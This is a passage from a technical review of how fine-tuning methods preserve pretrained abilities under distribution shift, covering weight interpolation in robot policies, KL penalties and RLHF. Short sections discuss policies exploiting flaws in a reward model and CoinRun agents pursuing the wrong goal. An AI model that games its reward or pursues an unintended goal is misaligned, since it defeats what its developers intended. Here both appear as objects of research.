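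The choice of α mattered a great deal in LIBERO. Policies too close to the pretrained one scored near zero on the new tasks, and the chosen values were between 0.7 and 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.75 on the real robot. CLIP could also barely classify satellite or camera-trap images before fine-tuning, yet an equal mix of pretrained and fine-tuned weights worked well for them. Robot tasks may be more sensitive to α because a modest loss of accuracy in each action can add up to failure over a whole attempt.

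Lower learning rates made CLIP much more accurate under shift, but they were not a substitute for interpolation in the robot policy. On the mug task, they preserved more of the old skills but reduced success in altered scenes, possibly because the policy had not learned the new task well enough.

### Interpolating only the language model

A vision-language-action model can have a separate α for each of its three parts, the image encoder, the language model and the action expert. On the mug task, Yadav and colleagues searched over combinations of the three values and found that the language model's α mattered most. The best results came from setting it to 0.8 and leaving the other two parts fully fine-tuned. Across all three LIBERO tasks, interpolating only the language model worked about as well as interpolating the whole model.

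This is surprising because the altered scenes changed object positions, backgrounds and clutter, so one might expect the image encoder to matter most. The reason may be that the policy relates the picture to the instruction in the language model. The result comes from one simulator and one type of policy, and nobody has shown that it holds on a real robot.

The language model seems to need to adapt to the new task, but less than it does in ordinary fine-tuning, so the evidence does not support freezing it. In the RETAIN experiments, policies with a frozen language model did worse in altered scenes than interpolated ones. *PriorVLA* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) froze both the language model and the image encoder of a newer policy, π0.5, and trained only its action expert. Success under shift was 13.7 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent for full fine-tuning.

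### Tests by other groups

Guo and colleagues also tested RETAIN on π0.5, which became openly available only after the original experiments. They used six two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, with 50 demonstrations of each. In *RARA*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested RETAIN on four other RoboTwin tasks and on five tasks in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. The table gives success rates in per cent.

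| Simulator and policy | Original setting: fine-tuned | RETAIN | Altered setting: fine-tuned | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, π0.5, α = 0.98 | 66.2 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| RoboTwin, π0.5, α = 0.95 | 66.2 | 54.5 | 33.7 | 32.2 |
| RoboTwin, Diffusion Policy | 67.4 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 34.2 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.7 | 69.2 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 14.8 |

Averaging π0.5's fine-tuned weights with its pretrained weights raised its score under shift by 3 points when the pretrained weights had a 2 per cent share. This gain is probably more than chance, because full fine-tuning varied by only 0.4 points (one standard deviation) across three training seeds. With a 5 per cent share, π0.5 lost 11.7 points in the original setting and gained nothing under shift. CLIP lost nothing on ImageNet even with a 50 per cent share.

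The results in the bottom two rows are much worse, by far more than the variation between the three seeds. Kang and colleagues suggest that RoboCasa was difficult because GR00T had learned from real DROID images and then had to adapt to simulated kitchens. Such a large change might move the weights so far that the averaged weights preserve neither the old behaviour nor the new. This is plausible, but they don't report how far the weights moved. Their other policy, Diffusion Policy, has no language model and had learned from only about 2,000 demonstrations, so the trend in the RETAIN experiments would predict little benefit from averaging.

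The search also covered only α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while the LIBERO experiments had needed values up to 0.9. Since α = 1 is the fine-tuned policy, a search that included values close to 1 should not have given a result 38 points below it.

The length of fine-tuning may explain some of the disagreement. Yadav and colleagues stopped training at the earliest point where the policy performed best in the original setting, which took 500 to 1,500 steps when they used only the new demonstrations. Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps by default. Longer training could move the weights further from their pretrained values and make averaging riskier. Nobody has compared the two lengths on the same task, and neither group repeated the original real-robot tasks.

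RETAIN had almost no advantage under a harder shift, from the tasks used in fine-tuning to different ones. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks and tested it on 30 others for which it had no demonstrations. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 8.8 per cent of attempts, and RETAIN with α at 0.9 succeeded in 9.3 per cent. Both failed every attempt at more than 20 of the 30 tasks. Interpolation may help a policy do a learned task in a new scene without helping it do a different task.

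### Penalties, low-rank updates and frozen copies

The same two groups tested other ways of preserving a pretrained policy. LoRA had the highest success rate of any method for π0.5 in the original RoboTwin setting, at 78.7 per cent, but its success rate under shift was 26.0 per cent, 7.7 points lower than full fine-tuning.

RARA first finds pretraining demonstrations of similar tasks and trains the policy to represent the new scenes like matching moments in those demonstrations. It then fine-tunes on the new task with a hidden-state penalty like the one ANCHOR uses for reward models, but computed on the pretraining demonstrations instead of the new ones. The full method scored 58.3 per cent under shift in RoboTwin, 11 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

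The penalty alone did not produce that gain. Without the first stage, success rose from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent in the original setting but was 46.2 per cent under shift, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. When Kang and colleagues replaced the similar demonstrations with random ones, the full method's success under shift fell to 34.9 per cent. This was worse than not preserving behaviour at all, so computing a proximity penalty on whatever pretraining data is at hand can be harmful.

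PriorVLA keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained action expert alongside the one being fine-tuned. The trainable expert receives the frozen copy's hidden states through a small set of learned tokens. On the six RoboTwin tasks, this raised the success rate under shift from 33.7 to 48.3 per cent, but each prediction took about 40 per cent longer. In a separate set of runs, the full method scored 49 per cent, and a version whose frozen copy had random weights scored 43 per cent. The copy's pretrained weights therefore account for about 6 points of the gain, and the rest must come from other parts of the design.

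### Scaling an update to OpenVLA-OFT

Interpolation is easier when the pretrained policy can already do the task. Two studies from 2026 use it in this setting with OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model. One of them, *Agentic-VLA*, averages versions of the model adapted to related tasks. It uses the average only as a starting point for more training, which can correct a poor average.

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, used the scaled policy directly. They wanted the robot to carry objects higher without losing its other abilities. They froze the model's 7 billion weights and learned an update controlled by 256 numbers, using a reward for carrying height instead of demonstrations. Multiplying the update by α interpolates the weights, as it does in R-Adapter.

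The policy was fine-tuned on two LIBERO tasks and tested on eight others, with 50 starting positions for each. The original policy succeeded 96 per cent of the time on those eight. The full update raised the carrying height by 65 millimetres but cut success to 54 per cent. Averaging the original and fine-tuned policies, with a weight of α = 0.6 on the fine-tuned one, kept 32 millimetres of the added height and brought success back to 93 per cent. Linear interpolation between the two policies' success rates would predict only 71 per cent.

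The benefit depended on how the update was learned. The 256-number update had a larger effect at full strength when learned by evolutionary search than by a gradient-based method. But scaling the evolutionary update down until success on the other tasks reached 90 per cent left only 8 per cent of that effect, compared with 56 per cent for the gradient-based update. Each result comes from one training run in simulation. The model had also trained on all the LIBERO tasks beforehand, so the experiment measures how well a policy keeps skills it already has and provides little evidence about learning a new task that must work in unfamiliar scenes.

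## Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Most robot policies in the fine-tuning experiments were trained to copy recorded demonstrations, so their behavior didn't affect their training data. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from data it generates itself. It acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

Staying close to the starting model has helped language models keep their old skills during reinforcement learning. In a 2023 study, averaging the weights from before and after training worked better than most alternatives. In a 2025 study, the distance between the outputs of the original and trained models predicted forgetting better than the distance between their weights. In games and control tasks, a policy can also forget how to handle situations it no longer reaches, and a penalty computed on its current behaviour does little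 to prevent this. The agents in CoinRun, a well-known test of goal misgeneralization, were trained from scratch, so their results cannot show whether robust fine-tuning preserves a goal.

### Learning from self-generated data

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. For a language model, that history is the prompt and the tokens already written. The reward usually comes after the response is complete, often from a reward model.

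Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example responses. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, its loss is

L_SFT = −E[ log π(y | x) ], with y taken from the examples

Reinforcement learning with policy gradients, a common family of algorithms, uses

L_RL = −E[ A(x, y) log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from the model itself

The advantage A measures how much better a response scored than the model's other responses to the same prompt. If a model solves a maths problem in one of four attempts, training makes the correct response more likely and the other three less likely. If all four attempts fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

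Each policy update also changes the data for the next one. In a game, an agent that learns to jump over a pit begins to see what lies beyond it, though the game has not changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separate ordinary changes in the policy from five other sources of shift: where an episode starts, what the agent observes, how its policy is carried out, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. Across published benchmarks and their own experiments in a simple grid world, no algorithm did best under every kind of change. A policy that handles new scenery may still fail when the controls respond differently.

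### What the KL penalty constrains

Developers of language models often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The policy then maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Here r is the reward, π_ref is a frozen reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. That model has often already had supervised fine-tuning, and the penalty can't restore anything lost in that stage.

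Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) set β, the weight on the penalty, to 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. If their policy made every token of a 50-token summary 1.5 times as likely as before, the logarithm in the penalty would be 50 × ln 1.5, or about 20, and the penalty would subtract about one point of reward. The change would increase the net reward if the new summary scored more than about a point higher.

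If the policy could represent any distribution and training ran to the optimum, the result would be

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. A good response and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model therefore end up with the same probability if they have the same reward and the same starting probability.

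The penalty applies to output probabilities, so the weights can change a lot as long as those probabilities stay similar. As in supervised fine-tuning, the penalty directly limits changes only on the prompts used to compute it. In reinforcement learning, it does so only for responses that the policy currently generates.

The direction of the KL penalty also matters. Suppose the reference model has ten equally likely responses to a prompt, and the policy learns to give just one of them every time. The usual penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is then ln 10, or about 2.3, and subtracts only 0.12 from the reward at β = 0.05. KL(π_ref ‖ π) would be infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to nine responses that the reference model uses. The usual penalty is therefore much better at discouraging unfamiliar responses than at keeping all the familiar ones.

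### Generalization after learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses a reward model trained on people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues tested how well the resulting policies cope with new kinds of input. They started with LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, and trained it to summarize posts from the website Reddit:

1. They fine-tuned it on about 120,000 posts with example summaries.
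2. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries.
3. They trained the fine-tuned model further on the reward model's scores, with the KL penalty.
4. They tested the models from steps 1 and 3 on Reddit posts and, with no further training, on news articles.

The experiments also included best-of-n sampling, with 16 summaries from the supervised model. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries and chose the better one in each pair.

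On both posts and news, the RLHF policy won more often than the supervised model, and best-of-16 won more often still. But all three win rates fell by a similar amount from posts to news. RLHF therefore improved the summaries on both tests but did not make the model much less sensitive to the shift.

The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8 per cent on Reddit comparisons to 71.6 per cent on news, where people also agree with each other less. The reward model could still rank summaries, but the summaries that best-of-16 chose from had become worse, which is consistent with best-of-16 losing as much as the supervised model.

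A small check against human judgments casts some doubt on the news result. Kirk and colleagues took 25 inputs from each test set and asked two people and GPT-4 to compare each model's summary with the reference. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

| | RLHF, judged by GPT-4 | Supervised, judged by GPT-4 | RLHF, judged by people | Supervised, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
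| Reddit posts | 40 | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| News articles | 24 | 8 | 30 | 30 |

GPT-4 rated the RLHF policy's news summaries above the reference in six of 25 cases, compared with two for the supervised model. The human judges saw no difference between the two policies. This sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the estimated size of RLHF's advantage on news depends heavily on GPT-4 being a reliable judge.

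For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues tested existing models, also based on LLaMA 7B, on two shifted test sets. On a varied collection of instructions, performance fell by similar amounts for the supervised and RLHF models. On requests with several connected steps, such as listing the items in a first-aid kit and then explaining each one, it fell much less with RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift.

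These comparisons don't isolate the effect of learning from reward. The RLHF policy received all the training the supervised model did, plus a second round based on thousands of human preferences. The main results also omit the original LLaMA, so they cannot show what was lost at either stage relative to the pretrained model. In the summarization experiments, the researchers froze the first 80 per cent of the layers, which limited forgetting independently of the KL penalty.

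### A narrower range of responses

RLHF made the policies' summaries much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post and scored the variety of their words and phrases, with higher scores meaning more variety. A 6.7-billion-weight version of OPT, another Meta language model, scored 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after RLHF. When they compared one summary from each of many posts, both models scored 0.87. The RLHF policy still responded to the post, but it gave almost the same summary of a given post every time.

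This change doesn't show up in an average win rate. It matters for creative writing and could also limit later training, because a policy can't earn a reward for a response it never tries.

Kirk and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, setting β to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher values made the summaries generally worse and also less varied. In theory, the optimal policy becomes more similar to the reference model, here the more varied supervised model, as β grows, so the training algorithm probably did not reach that optimum. Kirk and colleagues leave the cause open. Given their result, it is unsafe to assume that a policy trained with a large β has kept the behaviour of its reference model.

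A later method rewards variety directly. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding a curiosity reward to ordinary RLHF increased output diversity on the same summarization task by 18 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 14 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter one.

### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Reinforcement learning can also make a language model worse at tasks unrelated to the reward, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss on OpenLLaMA-3B in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained the model to follow instructions, then trained it on a reward for helpful and harmless responses. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily worsened, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

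Their main experiments used a simple form of learning from reward. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several responses from the policy and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then fine-tuned the policy on the kept responses and repeated the process. Like policy gradients, this method trains the policy on its own responses, but it never directly lowers the probability of bad ones.

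Lin and colleagues then compared ways of keeping the old skills, including early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and interpolation between the model's weights before and after reward training. All of them reduced the loss of old skills but also lowered the reward. Interpolation gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. They report similar conclusions from comparing interpolation with a KL penalty under PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

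Mixing in pretraining text, even up to four times as much as the reward-training data, did worse than interpolation on two of three groups of benchmarks. That text was about 0.01 per cent of the original pretraining data, so it lacked most of what the model had learned.

Lin and colleagues also divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks. When they interpolated only the block nearest the input and left the rest fully trained, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They argue that early layers learn features useful for many tasks, such as the meanings of words, so both versions of those layers contain useful features. In RETAIN's simulated robot tasks, the setting for the language model mattered most, so the best part of a network to interpolate may differ between kinds of policy.

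The paper's own method sets a separate α for each block, choosing the three values that earn the highest reward while keeping their average fixed. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the method had begun to overfit the reward.

The three-block version was applied to two published chatbots, both called Zephyr. Their developers had trained them with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and does not sample new responses.

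| | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (% correct) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Interpolated | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Interpolated | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score improved, though by less than 1.5 points. The table omits the models' scores before DPO, so it does not show how much DPO had lowered them or how much of that loss interpolation recovered. The benchmarks also all test skills the models already had, so they provide no evidence that interpolation makes a policy more helpful on unfamiliar requests.

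Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting performance on the reward. In their formula, α is the share of the reward-trained weights, so this value would keep only a fifth of the change from training. That is a surprisingly small share for a policy that loses no reward, so a developer who copies the value should first test α = 0 and α = 1.

WARP, a 2024 method, averages the weights of several policies, much as WARM does with reward models. Averaging could remove behaviors that only some of the policies learned but, as with WARM, would keep any that they all learned, such as exploiting a flaw in a shared reward model.

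### KL distance and forgetting

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning can change a model less than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, then measured accuracy on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. They did the same with OpenVLA, a robot policy, training it to pick up a can and then testing it on opening and closing drawers.

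At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the other benchmarks. The comparison used the best results from many settings, which makes it stronger evidence than a comparison with one baseline run. However, the lowest learning rate tested for supervised fine-tuning of language models was 10⁻⁵, and CLIP had become more robust at lower rates.

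To look for a cause, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. A network saw pictures of handwritten digits and had to name any digit with the same parity, so "2" was a correct answer for an 8. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing. The researchers fine-tuned it only on the digits, using five methods with about 500 runs each, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing.

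The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models' answers to the digit pictures. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Measure of change during fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned model ‖ starting model) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
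| Distance in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Distance in hidden states, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |

On the language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation (R² = 0.71). It is still useful because a developer can measure it on the new task without knowing which old skills are at risk.

Penalizing movement in weights or hidden states may still be useful despite the low scores for both. Those scores come from a three-layer network, and a measure that predicts forgetting poorly across different training methods could work as a penalty within one of them. For example, ANCHOR's hidden-state penalty helped reward models.

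### Why learning from reward can stay close

For a task where every answer is right or wrong, the closest perfect policy has a simple form. Let p be the starting model's distribution over answers and S the set of right ones. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives

q(y) = p(y)/p(S) for y in S, with KL(q ‖ p) = −ln p(S)

Suppose the digit network is given a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.18 to each even digit and 0.02 to each odd one. Rescaling the even digits' probabilities to sum to 1 raises each to 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.11 from the original distribution. Training on a supervised dataset that labels every even image "0" also produces perfect accuracy, but the KL divergence is 1.71. Supervised labels can thus move a model towards one arbitrary choice among many equally good ones.

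Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest perfect policy under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the policies form a particular kind of family, which neural networks generally do not. The proof also uses KL(π ‖ π_ref), but KL(π_ref ‖ π) was a slightly better predictor in their experiments.

The formula implies a limit on this benefit. A model that already answers correctly 90 per cent of the time can become perfect with a KL divergence of 0.11, while one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time needs at least 4.6. Reinforcement learning should therefore preserve the most when the starting model can nearly do the new task.

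Two experiments support the idea that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. The digit network forgot even less with supervised labels chosen to minimize KL divergence than with reinforcement learning. And supervised training on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off.

Another group had suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions and found that sampling from the model itself mattered, rather than using wrong answers. A method that sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the correct ones behaved like full reinforcement learning, while one that used wrong answers but took all its data from elsewhere behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

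The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain how a larger KL divergence on one task damages performance on another, and that it did not test the largest models. The supervised training data came from other models, DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. Their answers are likely to be far from what the starting model would write, so the comparison may exaggerate the forgetting a developer would see with examples closer to the model's own outputs.

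Two papers challenge the broader claim that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised fine-tuning memorizes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorization to training with the same prompt wording every time. Supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks when the prompts varied and the examples included worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning could generalize better than reinforcement learning when its data came from a careful mixture of sources and both methods could sample the same number of responses.

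Both papers concern accuracy on new versions of a task, not the loss of unrelated skills, so they do not contradict the link between KL divergence and forgetting. However, they make it harder to credit reinforcement learning itself for good results under shift, because supervised fine-tuning on better data can close the gap.

### States that a policy no longer visits

In a game, a policy's earlier actions determine which states it visits later, whereas a developer fine-tuning a language model to write single responses chooses the prompts and can keep including any that matter. Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) treat failed fine-tuning of game-playing policies as forgetting, in which the policy loses skills for states it no longer visits.

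Suppose a pretrained policy plays the second room of a two-room game well but has never seen the first. At the start of fine-tuning, it gets through the first room once in 100 attempts, so nearly all the training data comes from that room. Because the same weights control behaviour in both rooms, learning the first can erase the policy's skill in the second before it gets there often enough to practise. The final policy may then seem to have gained nothing from pretraining.

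An ordinary KL penalty gives little protection. In a game, it adds up the change in each state s, weighted by how often the current policy visits that state, d_π(s):

penalty = β Σₛ d_π(s) · KL( π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s) )

Changes in the second room barely affect the total if the policy rarely reaches that room, and have no effect if it never does. The measured KL divergence could also be small while the policy was losing most of what it had learned about that room.

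A developer could instead compute the penalty on recorded states from the second room, or start some episodes there. Both require knowing in advance which states matter. The choice of states can also backfire, as it did with RARA when the demonstrations were chosen at random. Weight interpolation does not depend on which states the policy visits, but it needs a low-loss path between the two policies, and if the averaged policy fails in the first room, it cannot use its skill in the second.

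Language models can have the same problem on tasks with many steps. A model that learns to write programs may stop reaching the error-fixing stage, either because it now fails earlier or because its first attempts have improved. It would then get little practice at fixing errors.

### CoinRun and the missing pretrained goal

Forgetting makes a policy less capable, whereas in goal misgeneralization the policy keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran to the end.

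The reward was correct throughout. In training, however, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so the data didn't favour either goal. Moving the coin separated the two goals. In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, this changed where things were at the start of an episode but not the rule for earning a reward.

The CoinRun result complicates an argument for reward modelling. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that understanding the reward function reveals what an agent is optimizing for, and so whether its intentions match the user's. In CoinRun, someone could understand the reward function completely and still be wrong about what the agents would do. Leike and colleagues do distinguish aligning the reward model from aligning the policy, and CoinRun is a failure to align the policy.

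Robust fine-tuning could not have helped these agents, because they started from random weights and had no earlier goal to preserve. Interpolating towards the starting weights would have mixed in noise. A KL penalty would have done no better. A random network gives roughly equal probability to each of its K possible actions, and the penalty then becomes

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = ln K − H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. Such a penalty only encourages the agent to act more randomly. That might help it explore, but it contains no preference for coins.

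### Testing goals directly

The language-model experiments don't show whether a policy has learned the right goal. Kirk et al. measured how often responses were preferred, while Lin et al. and Shenfeld et al. measured the loss of old skills. A policy with the wrong goal could do well on all these measures.

A version of CoinRun with a pretrained agent would test the idea directly:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin in random places, until it reliably goes to the coin.
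2. Fine-tune it on levels with new scenery and obstacles, where the coin is always at the end.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning with a KL penalty, and interpolate the ordinary fine-tuned agent with the original one.
4. Move the coin in the new levels, and count separately how often each agent reaches it, runs to the end without it, or gets stuck.

The last count matters because a less capable agent also runs past fewer coins. If interpolation halved the number of agents that ignored the coin but left the rest stuck at the first obstacle, it would have made those agents less capable without restoring the intended goal.

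Unless the ordinary fine-tuned agent ignores the coin at least some of the time, there is no loss for the other methods to reverse. The reverse experiment would also be worth running, starting with an agent that always runs to the end and fine-tuning it on levels with the coin in random places. In that experiment, the methods that stay closest to the starting agent should do worst, because they preserve the wrong goal.

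## Which explanation fits the results across settings

No single explanation covers the results on images, speech, reward models and robots. The best-supported explanation for why weight interpolation helps is that the pretrained and fine-tuned models make different errors, some of which cancel in the average. Averaging works only if both models are reasonably good and a low-loss path connects them. Varied pretraining data makes the pretrained model more useful to average in. Part of the benefit comes from changing the pretrained model less, especially when the baseline was badly tuned.

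### Six explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing ability:** the pretrained model can already do the shifted task | Gains only where the pretrained model scores well, and no higher than its own score | Gains where it scores badly, or above both models |
| **Shared path:** both models have the same output format, and a low-loss path joins their weights | Averaging works with a path and fails without one | Similar gains from models with no path between them |
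| **Complementary errors:** the two models make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some | An average that beats both models, mainly when they are similarly accurate | No gain from averaging two good models that make different mistakes |
| **Pretraining coverage:** the pretraining data include examples like the shifted data | Larger gains with more varied data, and none on kinds of input missing from it | Equal gains on kinds of input missing from the data |
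| **Smaller update:** ordinary fine-tuning changes the model too much | A lower learning rate or earlier stopping does as well as any special method | Well-chosen smaller updates that gain less |
| **Close behaviour:** outputs or hidden states need to stay close, not weights | Penalties on outputs or hidden states beat penalties on weights | Weight penalties that do as well |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, varied pretraining data might be why a pretrained model makes different errors from its fine-tuned version.

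### The results side by side

A simple baseline helps to compare settings. Choosing at random between the two models, with probability α for the fine-tuned one, gives an expected accuracy of

A_mix = (1 − α)A₀ + αA₁

where A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The table shows how far the averaged model scored above or below this mix. Scores are for shifted data, with α at 0.5 unless the row gives another value. The PaliGemma row assumes an even split, and the mix is only approximate for iWildCam's F1 score.

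| Setting | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Difference from mix | Bearing on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, five ImageNet variants | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | +5.9 | Beats both models, as complementary errors predict |
| CLIP, iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | +18.4 | Against existing ability |
| PaliGemma, question answering | 37.2 | 62.6 | 53.5 | +3.6 | A path, but one model much weaker |
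| Whisper, read Turkish (error rate, α = 0.7) | 8.26 | 8.34 | 8.32 | 0.0 | Almost no loss to reverse |
| Llama reward model, UltraFeedback | about 50 | 68.7 | 53.9 | about −5 | No low-loss path |
| OpenVLA-OFT robot, other tasks (α = 0.6) | 96 | 54 | 93 | +22 | Fits existing ability |
| GR00T robot, RoboCasa | – | 44.3 | 14.8 | – | Suggests a missing path |

A low-loss path only requires the averaged model to do at least as well as the mix. An averaged model can beat the mix and still be a poor choice, as PaliGemma's was. CLIP's averaged model beat both of the original models, which a low-loss path alone does not explain.

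### Existing ability and pretraining coverage

The explanation based on the pretrained model's existing ability fits the results on ImageNet-R and on unseen birds, where interpolation mostly restored ability lost during fine-tuning. It does not fit the iWildCam results, where averaging helped even though the pretrained model was weak.

A looser version is more plausible. The pretrained network may contain useful features even if its zero-shot classifier uses them poorly. On Camelyon, for example, training a new final layer on the frozen network worked far better than classifying with CLIP's captions. However, the looser version is hard to refute because it allows a gain at any starting score.

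The evidence that pretraining coverage explains robustness is strongest for CLIP before fine-tuning. Crabbé and colleagues found that CLIP models pretrained only on captioned ImageNet images lacked this robustness, typically losing more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on variants of that dataset.

There is less evidence that coverage determines how much interpolation helps. The best evidence is that Yadav and colleagues' robot policies gained more from averaging when they had more pretraining data. But a model with broad pretraining can still lose most of its accuracy in fine-tuning, as CLIP did in ImageNet-RIB. A better test would apply interpolation to a CLIP model pretrained only on natural images. If that model gained as much on sketches as ordinary CLIP does, coverage could not explain the gain.

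### Smaller updates

Large gains over a badly tuned baseline can come from changing the model less during fine-tuning. In ImageNet-RIB, a gentler optimizer and a lower learning rate recovered more of one CLIP model's accuracy than interpolation did.

It does not explain everything. In the 2021 CLIP experiments, only a running average of the weights matched interpolation, and one version of it is interpolation in another form. Wortsman and colleagues started this average at the zero-shot weights θ₀ and updated it after each of T training steps:

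μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

In the final average, the zero-shot weights θ₀ have a share of β^T and the weights from training make up the rest, so the average matches interpolation with α = 1 − β^T. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, the share of θ₀ is 37 per cent.

The reward-model experiments by Le and colleagues support the same conclusion. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping achieved about a third of ANCHOR's gain over the ordinary student on Anthropic Helpful and half of it on UltraFeedback. A smaller LoRA update achieved less on both. In RETAIN's simulated robot task, a lower learning rate even reduced success in altered scenes.

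### Complementary errors in CLIP

If two models make the same mistakes, averaging them cannot help much. Wortsman and colleagues compared the mistakes of zero-shot CLIP with those of a version with only its final layer fine-tuned, a case where averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. They counted the images on which the two models disagreed and one was right. They found more such images for this pair than for two final layers trained on different halves of ImageNet, both on ImageNet and under shift.

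They then checked which model's prediction the average matched when the two disagreed. On ImageNet, it matched the fine-tuned model more often. On most of the shifted sets, it matched the zero-shot model more often, though ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet, was an exception. Confidence, measured by the gap between a model's two highest scores, followed a similar pattern. The zero-shot model was more confident under shift, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. An average can thus match the better model more often on each kind of data without a separate mechanism for choosing between them.

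Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that, after fine-tuning the whole network, the interpolated model was right on many shifted images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models got wrong. On ImageNet-R, the gain from these images was larger than the interpolated model's total improvement over the better of the two models. On images that exactly one of the two got right, the interpolated model did worse than the better one.

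Some of these corrections could be due to chance, because averaging the weights of a nonlinear network changes its predictions unpredictably. Lin and colleagues allowed for this by subtracting the opposite cases, about 0.5 per cent of each dataset, in which both models were right and the averaged model was wrong. The amount subtracted may be too small, since images that both models classify correctly are probably easier, and their predicted labels less likely to change by chance.

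### How different misleading cues can cancel

Their explanation distinguishes reliable features, such as an animal's shape, from spurious ones, such as its background, which match the class in training but may not elsewhere. Suppose that in the training images, dogs are always black and indoors, camels are brown and on sand, and cows are spotted and on grass. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. One model uses shape and background and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other uses shape and fur and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined prediction is correctly "dog".

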